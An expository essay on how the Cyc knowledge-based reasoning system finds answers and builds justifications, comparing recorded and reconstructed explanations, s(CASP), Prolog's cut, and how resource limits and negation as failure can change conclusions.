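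According to *The Cyc® System* (Siegel, Goolsbey and colleagues, 2004), the engine keeps intermediate results in temporary "problem stores" in memory, so it can continue without repeating steps if the user gives it more time. Experienced users can examine an inference in the inference browser, whether or not the query succeeded. The browser shows the rules and facts the engine used, the transformations that took place and the contexts that were visible. Cyc therefore has more information about a search than it needs for a proof, as MYCIN does with its history tree.

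The Tactician chooses each step by picking a task for the Worker from a store of possible tasks. Above it, the Strategist selects one or more Tacticians based on the available resources and stops any that exceed their limits. In the example, the engine could start with either literal. If Bob were not an animal, starting with the hierarchy would let the engine skip all the rules about whom Homer likes.

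According to Lenat and Marcus, at each step the most efficient module that can make progress on the problem does so, and this repeats until Cyc has solved the problem or run out of resources. Modules also estimate their own running time, and Cyc does not call modules whose estimates are too long.

According to Cycorp's promotional material, the engine spends 90% of its time on HL modules, 9% on meta-level rules that consider a change of tactics and 1% on rules that consider a change of strategy. A change of tactics might be trying to disprove a statement instead of proving it. The material describes no measurement, so these round figures are more useful as a sketch of the design than as data. They do indicate that some of Cyc's control consists of rules, as in MYCIN's meta-rules and NEOMYCIN. A rule that switches the engine from proof to disproof can determine which argument the user sees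 without being a step in that argument.

### Four modules

Lenat and Marcus give examples of modules that range from very general to quite narrow. One of the most general handles transitive relations, for questions such as whether Austin is physically located in the Milky Way. If Austin is in Texas and Texas is in the United States, then Austin is in the United States, and the same reasoning extends outwards to the Milky Way. A theorem prover working on the EL assertions might have to follow dozens of these links. The module has already computed and stored the transitive closure, which is the set of all pairs of places connected by such a chain, so it can look up the answer in one step.

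Storing the closure takes more space than storing only the direct links. In a similar example from Cycorp, about a dozen links lead from "dog" to "partially tangible" through concepts such as "canine" and "mammal". A chain of twelve links connects thirteen concepts, which form 78 ordered pairs from lower to higher. The closure stores all 78, although people need to enter only twelve. The closure also speeds up negative answers. If a pair is missing from a complete closure, no chain of stored links connects its members, so the program does not have to search for one.

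This module does not follow the links when it answers the question. If Cyc then displays the chain from Austin to the Milky Way, the chain shows why the stored pair is correct but does not record the lookup. The chain might match the earlier computation that built the closure, but a program can also construct such a chain after the fact.

Another module solves problems that amount to *n* linear equations in *n* unknowns. For example, adding *x* + *y* = 10 and *x* − *y* = 4 gives 2*x* = 14, so *x* is 7 and *y* is 3. A general prover would need axioms for arithmetic and would have to search through them. The user can confirm the result by putting 7 and 3 back into the equations, without knowing which method the module used.

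A narrower module recognises quadratic equations and applies the quadratic formula. For an equation *ax*² + *bx* + *c* = 0, with *a* not zero, the formula gives *x* = (−*b* ± √(*b*² − 4*ac*)) / (2*a*). The solutions of *x*² − 5*x* + 6 = 0, for example, are 2 and 3. Substitution can confirm that each is correct, but it would not reveal the missing solution if a faulty module returned only 2. Factoring the equation into (*x* − 2)(*x* − 3) = 0 gives the same two solutions. A trace that displayed this factorisation would be a valid proof, but it would not be an accurate record of what the module did.

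The last example is a module that detects when a chemical equation needs balancing and calls an algorithm written for that task. For burning propane, a correct result is C₃H₈ + 5O₂ → 3CO₂ + 4H₂O, with three carbon, eight hydrogen and ten oxygen atoms on each side. Again, the result is easy to check without knowing how the program found it.

Yuret stressed that the specialised engines of the 1990s still performed deductive inference, on symbols held in more convenient data structures. Skipping the general proof steps does not in itself make a conclusion less certain, but the user has to trust that the module's code is correct and that its copy of the knowledge agrees with the EL version. The user can easily check an answer to an equation independently, but to check the transitive module's answer, they need the chain of links, even though the module did not use it to answer.

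### From 20 modules to over 1,100

Cyc had 20 such reasoners by 1989 and more than 1,100 by 2023, according to Lenat and Marcus. In between, Yuret wrote of dozens in 1997, and Siegel and colleagues of hundreds in 2004. The exact total depends on what counts as a module. Cycorp gives over 1,100 as the number of both inference engines and redundant representations of knowledge, although a new module does not always need its own representation.

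Many of the additions came from practical applications. Sometimes Cyc gave the right answers for a new application but took too long. The team then showed Cyc's step-by-step reasoning to human experts who could do the task quickly, and asked how they avoided such a cumbersome process. This often led to a new module, sometimes with a new notation for it to work on. The chemistry module came about this way, after the team adopted a special notation for chemical equations.

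The experts could see from a trace that a chain of reasoning was longer than it needed to be, without knowing anything about Cyc's scheduling. But their advice also changed what later traces could contain. Before the new module was added, the engine worked through the long chain, so a trace could contain the actual steps. Afterwards, a fast algorithm produced the same answer, and a detailed chain for that part would have to come from somewhere else. Cyc can instead represent a module's work in a justification as a single item, an HL support.

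### The general prover that Cyc switched off

For most of its history, Cyc had a general theorem prover alongside its specialised modules. The prover used resolution, a method of combining statements until they yield a contradiction. Siegel and colleagues listed the prover in 2004 as part of the inference engine. In principle it could work on any problem, but it was so slow that Cyc used it only as a last resort.

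General provers had trouble with Cyc's knowledge in other settings too. Ramachandran, Reagan and Goolsbey (2005), in *First-Orderized ResearchCyc*, translated around 90% of the ontology of ResearchCyc, a version of Cyc for researchers, into first-order logic and ran three general theorem provers, Vampire, SPASS and E, on the translation. They concluded that common-sense knowledge does not require higher-order logic, but that higher-order logic makes reasoning with such knowledge much more efficient. This conclusion is about the language. It does not show how much of Cyc's speed comes from the modules, because moving from Cyc to Vampire changes both the language and the engine. Goolsbey was an architect of Cyc's engine, so this was not an outside evaluation.

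In a footnote to his paper with Marcus, Lenat says that the team "quietly" turned off Cyc's own prover about ten years before the paper appeared. He reports that over a million queries in a row had called on the prover as a last resort and timed out, and that the same thing had been happening for decades. He says the only effect of turning it off was that Cyc sometimes ran a little faster.

Switching off the prover changed Cyc's search control but not its facts or rules, and over a million timeouts are strong evidence that Cyc lost few answers, if any. That evidence applies only to the time limits then in force, and the prover might have solved some of those queries with an hour or a week. The queries were also harder than most, because the modules had already failed to settle them. Lenat does not report a trial with longer limits. Still, a user who needs a reply within seconds loses nothing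 when Cyc drops a component that would not have replied in time.

Turning off the general prover left Cyc without a fallback for queries that no module can handle. Even with unlimited time, Cyc may now fail to prove a statement that follows from its knowledge because it has no suitable module or rule application. With the prover on, the guarantee of eventually finding such a proof was worthless in practice under the usual time limits, but a user could at least have tried to extend them.

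The footnote seems inconsistent with the paper's main illustration of "Why?", the smiling parent example, which is a resolution proof of the kind a general prover produces. Lenat and Marcus present it as a sketch of Cyc's main reasoning mechanism, which they describe as "akin to" theorem proving. Elsewhere in the paper, they explain that specialised modules do the reasoning and that the general prover is off.

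A backward chain could reach the same conclusion from the same common-sense rules. To prove that the parent is smiling, the engine would try to prove that something has made the parent happy. It would then need to prove that the parent loves someone, that this person has accomplished something significant, and that the parent knows about it. The facts about the daughter and her first step would satisfy these goals. The trace would contain no negated question and no contradiction. Both proofs support the answer, and the published one is a clear way to teach deduction, but it is a less reliable guide to how Cyc would answer the question today.

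### What outsiders can inspect

Lenat died in 2023. A leadership page from late 2025 names Stephen Garrison as president and chief executive of Cycorp, and credits Goolsbey with the design and primary implementation of Cyc's inference mechanism and its "1000+ reasoning modules". Little public news of the company seems to have appeared in 2026, so descriptions of the engine from 2023 and earlier remain the main guide to how it works.

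These descriptions leave out much of the detail. Lenat and Guha's 1990 textbook covered dozens of HL modules, but the engine's code and the full list of modules are proprietary, according to Knowledge (XXG), a copy of Wikipedia's text. In its public glossary, Cycorp defines HL modules, tactics and the inference harness in a few sentences each and reserves the rest of these entries for employees.

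A licensed user can still test how search control affects answers without seeing the code. The 2004 version let users adjust dozens of inference parameters, so they could ask the same question under different settings and compare the answers. If the answer changed, they would know the setting mattered for that query. They would need the inference browser, and perhaps help from someone at Cycorp, to find out which module or scheduling decision was responsible.

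## What a Cyc justification contains

Users can read Cyc's justifications without access to its code. Cycorp defines a justification as a list of supports that show why an inference returned an answer. Each support is either an assertion, meaning a fact or rule in the knowledge base, or an HL support, which stands for reasoning by specialised code. A reader can trace an assertion back to whoever entered it. How much a reader can check an HL support depends on what it stands for.

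### Assertions and deductions

An assertion has a sentence, a truth value and a microtheory, which is the context in which the sentence holds. If a person or an outside program entered the assertion, Cyc also keeps an "asserted argument", a record of who stated it and when. According to Cycorp's *Cyc is a revolutionary AI platform* (2021), the justifications for every assertion end in something that a source told Cyc.

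In a Cyc application for the Cleveland Clinic, a researcher might ask for patients who had appendectomies "in 2016 and 2017". Cyc takes "and" to mean "or" because it has a rule that a part, once removed from an object, generally can't be removed again. A reader who sees that rule in a justification can judge it without medical training and without knowing who wrote it. The source matters more for claims that a reader can't judge, and the record of it may be old. Cycorp says that typically over 95% of the knowledge behind an answer and its justification entered Cyc years earlier, about ten years on average.

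Some facts come from outside the knowledge base. *Common Sense Reasoning* (Panton, Matuszek and colleagues, 2006) explains that Cyc leaves share prices and similar data in their original databases and looks them up when needed. A reader who checks a share price an hour after the query may find a different figure, and can confirm the original only if someone saved it.

When a forward rule fires, Cyc stores the conclusion with a deduction, a data structure that links the conclusion to the assertions it came from. If the doughnut rule were forward, Cyc would store the conclusion that Homer likes Bob with a deduction that cites the rule and the fact about Bob. A reader who asked about the conclusion a year later could trace it back to both premises, but Cyc would have taken those steps when the rule fired, before the query.

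An assertion can have more than one argument. If a user had also typed in that Homer likes Bob, Cyc would keep the user's statement alongside the deduction. Cyc has a truth maintenance system, which keeps stored conclusions in line with their premises. If someone deleted the fact about the doughnuts, the system would have to remove the conclusion that Homer likes Bob unless the user's statement still supported it.

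Panton and colleagues describe Cyc's arguments as chains that list the ground facts, rules and inference methods behind a conclusion. They illustrate this with the query "Can the Earth run a marathon?" Part of the inference tree shows that the Earth can't, based on a more general proof that inanimate objects can't run marathons. The reader can check that the general claim is reasonable and that it covers the Earth. The listed inference methods also show what kind of reasoning each link involved, but not why the engine chose that method or what else it tried.

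### What an HL support stands for

Cycorp's *HL support* defines an HL support as a way of packaging justifications that are "either impractical or impossible to manifest". A single HL support can stand for many justifications, sometimes thousands or millions.

The number can grow this large because a hierarchy may contain several routes between the same two concepts. For example, if there were two ways to make each of the dozen steps from "dog" to "partially tangible", there would be 2¹² = 4,096 routes, each a separate justification for the same conclusion. With twenty steps there would be 2²⁰, or just over a million. A program could list them all, but this would serve no purpose because any one of them is enough.

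Some HL supports are guaranteed to reduce to assertions. If Cyc displays those assertions, a reader can check each one and its source, as with any other fact or rule. The reader then doesn't have to trust the module's code, because the assertions are enough to establish the conclusion.

Negative answers are harder to audit. Reed (2002), writing from Cycorp to a mailing list about web ontologies, gave two examples of how Cyc might explain an answer from its subsumption modules, which reason over a graph of classes. A dog has fur because dogs are a subclass of mammals, and mammals have fur. A plant does not have fur because plants and animals are disjoint classes, and animals are the only things Cyc knows of that have fur. The reader can look up whether the two classes are disjoint. But the statement about the "only things" appears to mean that a search found no other furry things, so the reader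 would have to repeat the search to check it. Even that would cover only the knowledge base, and there might be furry things that nobody had entered.

Other HL supports represent reasoning that programmers have written as code. Cyc uses code to calculate the successor of a number, for instance, or to turn an unordered collection into an ordered list. Panton and colleagues mention an expert system that approved a car loan for an 18-year-old who claimed to have had the same job for twenty years. A rule that nobody can have worked for longer than they have lived would catch the error. In a justification, the rule and the two figures could appear as assertions, but code would compare 20 with 18. Nobody needs a proof of that comparison. If a module outputs a delivery schedule as the cheapest possible, however, the reader can inspect the inputs and the schedule but has to trust the code or write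 another program to check that no cheaper one exists.

Cycorp also distinguishes three types of HL support, mainly by how Cyc stores them. The oldest type takes its support from deductions already in the knowledge base. The second wraps the support in an object that is easier to index and cache, which speeds up truth maintenance. The third consists of HL supports in the form of assertions in the knowledge base. Cycorp does not match these types to the distinction between supports that reduce to assertions and supports that represent code.

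Cycorp's definition limits some of the larger claims for Cyc's explanations. Siegel and colleagues say the engine can provide "complete explanations", including the names of its sources, and Lenat and Marcus promise the provenance of every fact and rule that an argument used. That promise can be literally true even when a step relied on code, because code is neither a fact nor a rule. But the provenance of a calculation's inputs does not show that the calculation was right. The claim that justifications end in what a source told Cyc also needs an exception for HL supports that represent code.

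### Is Austin in the Milky Way?

A justification can consist entirely of true assertions and still leave it unclear how Cyc arrived at the answer. In the Austin example from Lenat and Marcus, the module for transitive relations only looks up the stored pair "Austin, Milky Way". A user who then asks why might see this chain:

1. Austin is in Texas.
2. Texas is in the United States.
3. The United States is on Earth.
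4. Earth is in the Solar System.
5. The Solar System is in the Milky Way.

The displayed links may accurately record an earlier computation, although the engine did not follow them to answer this question. When Cyc first computed the pair, perhaps because someone had just entered one of the links, it may have saved the links it used. If Cyc stored only the pair, some other routine has to search for a chain when the user asks for one.

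The two possibilities can lead to different displays. Suppose the knowledge base also states that Austin is in Travis County and that Travis County is in Texas. Cyc might have computed the pair through the direct link from Austin to Texas, while a later search found the route through the county. Both chains are valid, and a reader who saw either one could not tell which one Cyc had used to put the pair in the table.

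It is unclear from Cycorp's published descriptions whether Cyc records the chain or rebuilds it. Cyc may have recorded some of these chains, since the oldest type of HL support draws on deductions already in the knowledge base. But Cycorp introduced HL supports for justifications that are impractical to write out, which suggests that Cyc doesn't keep a full chain for every stored pair. Rebuilding seems more likely for a relation with as many pairs as physical location, because most users never ask for a chain, and a program that still has the individual links can find one with little computation when someone does.

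### Cyc's 2005 explanation system

*Interactive Natural Language Explanations of Cyc Inferences* (Baxter et al., 2005), an AAAI symposium paper, describes a system that explains Cyc's inferences in English. The user composes a query from English templates, and Cyc tries to answer it by deduction. During inference, Cyc keeps an explicit record in memory of the facts, rules and calculations that produced successful proofs. The explainer translates a proof into English, citing outside sources where possible. It also reasons about the proof to find the best way to present it.

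The user therefore sees a recorded proof that the explainer has edited. Cycorp later said that an argument may be a thousand steps long, so Cyc picks out the few key steps worth showing to that user. The user can recover the omitted steps by continuing to ask for more detail about any step shown.

Failed branches cannot be recovered this way because the record covers only successful proofs. If the engine spent most of its time on a rule that led nowhere, the explainer has no information about that rule to present. For a failed query, a user would have to use the inference browser.

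The record's existence also doesn't settle the question about Austin, because the record could accurately list the table lookup as a single HL support and still leave the five links to be found later.

When deduction produces no answer, Cyc turns to abduction, filling the gaps in an argument with plausible guesses. It then offers a provisional answer, and the user can confirm or reject each guess. In the example of whether Fred speaks German, Cyc might assume that Fred is a German citizen and answer "yes". A reader who sees such a guess can infer that Cyc looked for a purely deductive answer and did not find one. The explanation would not necessarily show whether Cyc ran out of rules to try or out of time.

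### The case for rebuilt explanations

An accurate record of the Austin query might be a single line showing that the pair was in the table, which would be useless to someone who wants to know why Austin is in the Milky Way. Wick and Thompson (1992), in *Reconstructive expert system explanation*, argue generally for building a separate explanation. They argue that most explanation facilities provide little more than a trace of the detailed steps, so they suit the engineers who maintain a system far better than the people who use it.

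Wick and Thompson's earlier *Reconstructive Explanation* says that an effective explanation often has to reorganise the line of reasoning substantially and add information to support the result. This makes explanation a complex problem in its own right, one that requires knowledge of the domain as well as the original reasoning. They propose a computational model for this task and claim that it improves considerably on traditional methods.

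Clancey's restatement of MYCIN's meningitis rules illustrates why one might want this. A physician would learn more from it than from the original rules, although it left out conditions MYCIN had used and added reasons that were not in MYCIN. Cyc's 2005 explainer is more conservative, since it starts from a proof the engine found and mainly determines how that proof is presented.

McGuinness and Borgida (1995) reached a similar conclusion in work on description logics, which are restricted logics for reasoning about classes and their members. A program for such a logic may decide whether one class falls under another by a fast procedure that does not apply logical rules one at a time. A trace of that procedure would mean little to most users, so McGuinness and Borgida separated the explanation from the algorithm that found the answer. The program could then use the fastest method, and the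 explanation could still proceed by simple logical steps.

Their argument applies to at least part of Cyc, because Reed compared deduction in the subsumption modules to how description-logic programs work. For example, "Dogs are mammals, and mammals have fur" is a good answer to a question about dogs, whatever path the module took through its graph.

A rebuilt explanation can be valid, however, and still misdescribe how Cyc reached its answer. Suppose Cyc's table contains the pair "Austin, Milky Way" only because of a link that someone deleted last week, and a bug kept the table from being updated. The module finds the old entry and answers "yes". A separate routine then searches the current links, finds the chain through Texas and displays it. The answer and every link in the chain are correct, but the chain did not produce the answer. Worse, the display hides the bug. If another query depends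 on the deleted link and no other chain supports the result, Cyc will give a wrong answer from the same table.

Truth maintenance is supposed to prevent errors like this, but its code can have bugs too. An engineer looking for the cause of a wrong answer needs to know that it came from the table, and a chain built afterwards could send them to the wrong part of the system.

The objection is weaker for a user who only wants to know whether the answer is true. That user can check the chain through Texas against an atlas, which makes it better evidence than a report of the lookup. It would be sensible to offer both and label the rebuilt chain as rebuilt. Wick and Thompson's own distinction between engineers and end users supports this, since a trace that is too detailed for one group may be what the other needs.

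### A reasoner with fewer mechanisms

Another approach is to use an engine whose normal steps are simple enough to display. In *Building Trustworthy AI by Addressing its 16+2 Desiderata with Goal-Directed Commonsense Reasoning*, Tudor, Zeng and colleagues (2025) propose the open-source reasoner s(CASP) as an alternative to Cyc. They argue that it can support all sixteen of Lenat and Marcus's requirements, and two more, with a few mechanisms. They object that Cyc is proprietary and complex, that its many reasoners use a lot of processing power, and that choosing which to run adds further overhead.

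s(CASP) is a form of answer set programming, in which a set of rules determines one or more "stable models", or consistent sets of conclusions. Many answer set programs first replace the variables in the rules with every possible value and then hand the result to a SAT solver, a program that looks for a combination of true and false values that satisfies all the rules. s(CASP) does neither. It starts from the query and works backwards, much as the library program does.

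Tudor and colleagues use an example about birds. Under its rules, something flies if it is a bird and is not abnormal, and penguins are abnormal. "Not" here means that there is no evidence for the statement that follows. The facts are that Tweety is a bird and Pengu is both a bird and a penguin.

To show that Tweety flies, s(CASP) finds the fact that Tweety is a bird and then establishes that Tweety is not abnormal, because nothing makes Tweety a penguin. The justification is the trace of this successful derivation. The query of whether Pengu flies fails, so s(CASP) instead gives the trace of the negated query, which shows that Pengu does not fly because Pengu is a penguin and therefore abnormal.

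The s(CASP) justification for Tweety may be closer to the execution than Cyc's chain for Austin is. Each step in the tree is a goal that s(CASP) solved on the way to the answer, not one reconstructed from a stored result. But the tree contains only the derivation that succeeded. If the program had a rule about aeroplanes before the rule about birds, s(CASP) could try and fail to show that Tweety was an aeroplane, and the justification would not include the attempt.

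The explanation for Pengu is more informative than the result of a failed query, which usually includes no explanation. But it comes from a different query, so it gives the logical reason Pengu doesn't fly without describing how the attempt to prove that Pengu flies failed. It also depends on s(CASP) finishing the second derivation. If the first query stopped because of a time limit, there might be no successful derivation of either statement.

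An accurate trace can also show only part of what a program allows. Tudor and colleagues note that the rules "p if not q" and "q if not p" have two stable models, one with p and the other with q. A query about p can succeed by assuming q is false, and a query about q can succeed by assuming p is false. Each justification would match its own derivation, but a reader who saw only the first would not learn that assuming p is false is equally consistent.

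s(CASP) doesn't do all its work through rules, either. It has a constraint solver for arithmetic, which raises the same problem as an HL support that represents code. Tudor and colleagues give the example of a mortgage with a principal *P*, a repayment *R* in each period and a balance *B* still owing at the end. For 12 periods at an interest rate of 0.01, they report the result *P* = 6.14*R* + 0.38*B*. The standard formula, for *n* periods at rate *i*, is:

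*P* = *R* × (1 − (1 + *i*)⁻ⁿ) / *i* + *B* × (1 + *i*)⁻ⁿ

With their inputs, this gives about 11.26*R* + 0.89*B*. Their coefficients fit ten periods at a rate of 0.10, so the most likely explanation is that the query and the result come from different versions of the example. A reader can find the mismatch by redoing the calculation, but not from a justification that treats the solver's output as a single step.

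Tudor and colleagues describe applications including a chatbot, an adviser for physicians treating chronic heart failure, and a planner that carries out tasks in a simulated home. Each covers far fewer subjects than Cyc, so they don't show whether a few general mechanisms would be fast enough for a knowledge base of tens of millions of assertions. If s(CASP) answered the question about Austin by following all five location links, its justification would contain those links because it had used them. If its developers stored the connected pairs in advance to save time, as Cycorp did, the derivation would end at the stored pair, and any longer chain would have to come from somewhere else.

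## Pruned branches and resource limits that change the answer

Whether skipped branches matter depends on the kind of conclusion the search reached. If every line of a proof is a stored assertion or follows from earlier lines by a valid step, and no line relies on a failure to prove something, then the conclusion follows from the knowledge base, whatever the engine left unexplored. The library program could drop the route through Mara's contract, or run out of time just after finding her escort, and the proof that she may enter the archive would still be valid.

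A statement follows from the knowledge base if at least one proof of it exists, so finding one proof is enough to show that it follows. Showing that it does not follow requires either searching every possible derivation or giving a general argument that covers them all. Unexplored branches cannot invalidate a proof already found, but if the program has assumed that no proof exists, one of those branches may contain one.

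Many ordinary conclusions depend on the absence of a proof, an exception or another answer. Negation as failure treats a statement as false because the search failed to prove it. A program applies a default rule when it looks for an exception and finds none. A list of answers often implies there are no others, and a "best" answer implies that nothing better exists.

Suppose Tomas is a curator, as before, and the library asks for everyone who may enter. With a limit of four rule attempts, the program tries R1, R2, R4 and R5, and lists only Tomas. The proof for Tomas is correct, but the list is incomplete because it omits Mara. Chalupsky and Russ count a query like this as failed if it does not return all the answers the user expects. This definition is sensible, but only a user who already expects to see Mara will notice the failure.

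### Prolog's cut

A Prolog program consists of facts and rules, called clauses. Prolog answers queries by backward chaining, trying the clauses in the order they appear. A programmer can prune the search with the cut, written "!". When Prolog reaches a cut, it commits to the current clause and discards the untried alternatives for the goal that clause is meant to prove.

This program is meant to find the larger of two numbers:

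```
max(X,Y,X) :- X >= Y, !.
max(X,Y,Y).
```

The capital letters are variables, and ":-" means "if". The first clause gives X as the answer if X is at least as large as Y. The second gives Y as the answer, with no conditions.

For the query max(3,5,Z), Prolog tries the first clause, which fails because 3 is less than 5, and then the second, which gives Z = 5. The answer is right, but its proof tree is a single fact, max(X,Y,Y), with X = 3 and Y = 5. Read as logic, this fact means that the larger of any two numbers is always the second one, which is false. The proof tree omits the failed comparison that decided the answer because it contains only steps that succeeded.

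For max(5,3,Z), the comparison succeeds and the cut stops Prolog from trying the second clause, so it returns only 5. Without the cut, a user who asked for another answer would also get 3, with its own proof tree.

The cut does not always run when it should. Suppose the user enters the query max(5,3,3) to check whether 3 is the larger of 5 and 3. The first clause does not match because it requires the first and third numbers to be the same, so Prolog never reaches the comparison or the cut. It uses the second clause and answers "yes". The proof tree for this wrong answer has the same form as the one for the right answer about 3 and 5, so a reader checking them against the program would have to accept both.

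The remedy is to state the missing condition:

```
max(X,Y,X) :- X >= Y, !.
max(X,Y,Y) :- X < Y.
```

Now the proof for max(3,5,Z) includes the comparison 3 < 5, and the query max(5,3,3) fails. The cut only stops Prolog from testing the second clause after the first has succeeded. Prolog programmers call a cut like this "green", and one that changes the program's meaning "red". Kowalski's claim that control affects only efficiency holds for green cuts. The cut is in the same place in both versions of the program, so whether it is green or red depends on the other clause.

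A red cut is also enough to define negation as failure:

```
not(P) :- P, !, fail.
not(P).
```

If Prolog can prove P, the cut discards the second clause and "fail" makes "not P" fail. If it cannot prove P, it uses the second clause, and "not P" succeeds. Read as logic, the second clause means that everything is false. The proof tree for "not P" is again a single line, and it omits the failed search for P, which is the only real support for "not P". If something stopped that search early and Prolog treated the interruption as an ordinary failure, "not P" would succeed with the same proof tree.

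### Disjoint unless known otherwise

Cyc has a rule that depends on a failed search in this way. Lenat and Marcus ask how Cyc can tell that Bullwinkle the Moose and Mickey Mouse are different individuals. A general statement that moose and mice are disjoint would be enough, but covering the 10,000 most common types of living things would take on the order of a hundred million such statements. Cyc's ontologists instead gave it the Linnaean taxonomy and a single rule, by which Cyc assumes that any two biological groups are disjoint unless one is a specialisation of the other through a series of links.

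Sharma, Witbrock and Goolsbey (2016) define the two relations. If one collection specialises another, every instance of the first is also an instance of the second. If two collections are disjoint, they have no instances in common.

The following example is an illustration and not a report of how Cyc behaves. Suppose a program has the same rule and these four links:

*grey wolf* → *Canis* → *Canidae* → *Carnivora* → *Mammalia*

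A user asks whether grey wolves and mammals are disjoint. The program looks for a chain from one group to the other and may follow at most three links. Starting from the grey wolf, it reaches *Carnivora* and stops one link short. There is no chain in the other direction either. If the program treats this as a failure to find a chain, it applies the rule and prints:

1. The grey wolf and *Mammalia* are biological groups.
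2. Neither is known to be a specialisation of the other.
3. Therefore, no grey wolf is a mammal (by the disjointness rule).

The second line is wrong, since the knowledge base contains everything needed to show that grey wolves are mammals. The limit does not appear in the printed steps.

A positive answer found within the same limit remains correct under any higher limit. If the user asks whether grey wolves belong to *Carnivora*, for example, the program finds the chain of three links and correctly answers yes. Raising the limit to four adds the conclusion that grey wolves are mammals and removes the conclusion that they are not. With rules like this one, a longer search can remove conclusions as well as add them.

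To avoid the error, the program has to distinguish between a search that finished and one that it cut short:

| How the search for a chain ended | What this establishes | Answer to "Are they disjoint?" |
|---|---|---|
| Found a chain | One group specialises the other | No |
| Followed every link without finding a chain | The stored links contain no chain | Yes, by default |
| Stopped at the limit | Nothing either way | Unknown |

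Iterative deepening is one way to make the distinction. The program searches to a small depth, then starts again with a higher limit. Information Sciences Institute's *PowerLoom Overview Slides* list this among the search methods of PowerLoom, the reasoning system that includes WhyNot. In the wolf example, rounds with limits of one, two and three links all fail, but each cuts off a branch that could have continued. The program may treat the chain as absent only after a round fails without reaching its limit on any branch.

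Resource limits can also make saved results wrong. According to Chalupsky and Russ, PowerLoom stores successful subgoals and, "if warranted", failed ones, to avoid repeating the work. Suppose a program with a limit of three links has used one to get from the grey wolf to *Canis*. It has two left, but needs three to get from *Canis* to *Mammalia*. If it now records that *Canis* does not specialise *Mammalia*, it will give the wrong answer to a later question about *Canis* that it could have settled within the limit. The answer would then depend on which question the user asked first.

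Cyc avoids the problem in the wolf example because it stores the closure of such relations in a table in advance, so no depth limit applies. If the table is complete, a missing pair justifies applying the disjointness rule. If a fault had left out the pair of grey wolf and *Mammalia*, Cyc could make the same mistake even with unlimited time.

### Looking for exceptions

Exceptions can have exceptions. Lenat and Marcus give the example that teachers are typically sedentary, gym teachers are not, and a particular gym teacher may be an exception to that exception. A program that has found only that this person is a teacher answers "sedentary". If it searches further and finds that they teach gym, it answers "not sedentary", and if it then finds the individual exception, it answers "sedentary" again. A resource limit could stop the search at any of these points. Getting the same answer under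 two different limits is therefore weak evidence that the search has gone far enough.

Some systems, such as vaelii, a reasoning library with a notation much like Cyc's, limit the search for exceptions as a matter of policy. Vaelii's *Exceptions* gives the example of a rule that birds can fly, with an exception for flightless birds. Before applying the rule to a bird called Opus, the program checks whether Opus is flightless. It may use stored facts, the hierarchy of concepts and several special-purpose methods, but it may not chain backwards through other rules. If the facts say that Opus is a penguin and the hierarchy places penguins under flightless birds, the exception blocks the rule. If the program could only show that Opus is flightless by running a rule about clipped wings, the exception does not block the rule, and the program concludes that Opus can fly.

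The restriction prevents a check on one rule from starting an unlimited proof search. The documentation also explains that the rule goes ahead when the program cannot settle the exception, because otherwise a missing fact could silently suppress knowledge. As a result, a default conclusion means only that a restricted search found no exception. vaelii's *Negation as failure* defines its operator "unknown S" as true when S is not derivable, but the program evaluates it with the same restricted search. A statement can therefore count as unknown even though the rules would prove it.

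When an exception blocks a rule, vaelii can report both the rule and the exception, for example to a user who asks why Opus cannot fly. It also records blocked uses of a rule so that it can return to them if the exception goes away. It keeps at most 4,096 of these records per rule. Above that number it discards them and, when necessary, runs the rule over all the facts again, which takes longer but finds the same conclusions.

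A depth limit in the same program, however, can change the result. vaelii does not save the limit that a session used, so after a restart it rebuilds its record of blocked rules under the default limit. According to its documentation, in a narrow set of cases the result can differ from the session before the restart, even though the facts and rules on disk would be the same.

Cycorp says that Cyc's engine checks a rule's pragmas, or conditions of use, "eagerly" during inference, unlike its exceptions. Checking exceptions later makes sense if most lines of reasoning fail for other reasons, because the engine never has to look for exceptions to those. But the engine must then reserve time at the end to check a default conclusion for exceptions. A system that ran out of time before finishing this check would have to withhold the conclusion or label it as unchecked.

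### Cyc's time budgets

How long Cyc may work on a question depends on the application. Lenat and Marcus say conversation needs a response in about a quarter of a second, whereas a program drafting a 200-page grant proposal could take much longer. Cyc skips HL modules whose time estimates, or bids, are too high, and interrupts any module that runs past its bid. If the whole query exceeds its resources, Cyc suspends it and can resume later from its problem stores.

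*Guiding Inference with Policy Search Reinforcement Learning* (Taylor, Matuszek and colleagues, 2007) describes Cyc's inference as sound but not always complete, because limits on time or memory usually cut off very long queries. The inference harness also prunes whole branches that it predicts will be unproductive, and it can do so well before time runs out. Extra time helps the engine continue suspended work, but it helps with a pruned branch only if the engine returns to that branch.

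The pruning relies on estimates. Cyc's standard Tactician scores each possible step partly by its "productivity", which is related to the number of answers the step should generate. It usually prefers low productivity because that leaves fewer possibilities to follow up. For some types of step, the score also includes an estimate of completeness, or whether the step should yield all the true answers. This estimate would be useful to anyone relying on a list of answers, but a Cyc justification does not include it because it lists the supports for one answer.

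A clinical researcher might ask Cyc for patients who had appendectomies in 2016 or 2017. Cyc's inference parameters can limit the number of answers, the search time and the search depth. If the settings allow 500 answers and Cyc returns exactly 500, the list may omit hundreds of other patients even if every answer has a sound justification. The researcher could still study any listed patient as an example, but could not use the total to work out how common the operation was.

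Limits in seconds can also make the answer depend on the computer. A query that finishes in 140 seconds on one machine may time out on a slower one with the same knowledge and settings. Taylor and colleagues set a limit of 150 seconds per query and ran their experiments on machines with identical hardware. They measured the search itself by counting the steps, or tactics, that Cyc executed, partly because processor time depends on the machine. A limit on the number of tactics would be easier to reproduce, although users care more about how long they wait.

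Their experiment also required a decision about how bad it is to give up. They trained a replacement for Cyc's Tactician and scored it on a set of queries as follows:

score = −(number of tactics) − 10,000 × (number of queries missed)

Without the second term, the program could improve its score, where lower is better, by quickly deciding that queries were unanswerable. Giving up after 10 tactics on a query that needed 3,000 would add 10 points instead of 3,000. With the 10,000-point penalty, it adds 10,010. A query counted as missed only if Cyc's standard Tactician had answered it, so an answerable query that both programs failed to answer brought no penalty.

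### "Unknown" and "false"

Lenat and Marcus say that trustworthy reasoning requires, among other things, distinguishing between being unable to conclude P and being able to conclude that P is false. A system that does this needs at least three replies: "true" if it proves the statement, "false" if it proves the negation, and "unknown" if it proves neither. Chalupsky and Russ use "unknown" in this sense, assuming that a knowledge base is always an incomplete description of the world. A student report on Cyc, *CSE 663 Term Project*, also lists "unknown" as one of five truth values, separate from the two for false statements.

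Cycorp's glossary also defines the closed world assumption, under which anything that is not provable is false. This works well for a staff list that is kept complete, because anyone not on the list is not on the staff. But a program can observe only what it has proved so far, which may not be everything that is provable. If it applies the assumption after a timeout, it may treat a statement as false that it could have proved with more time.

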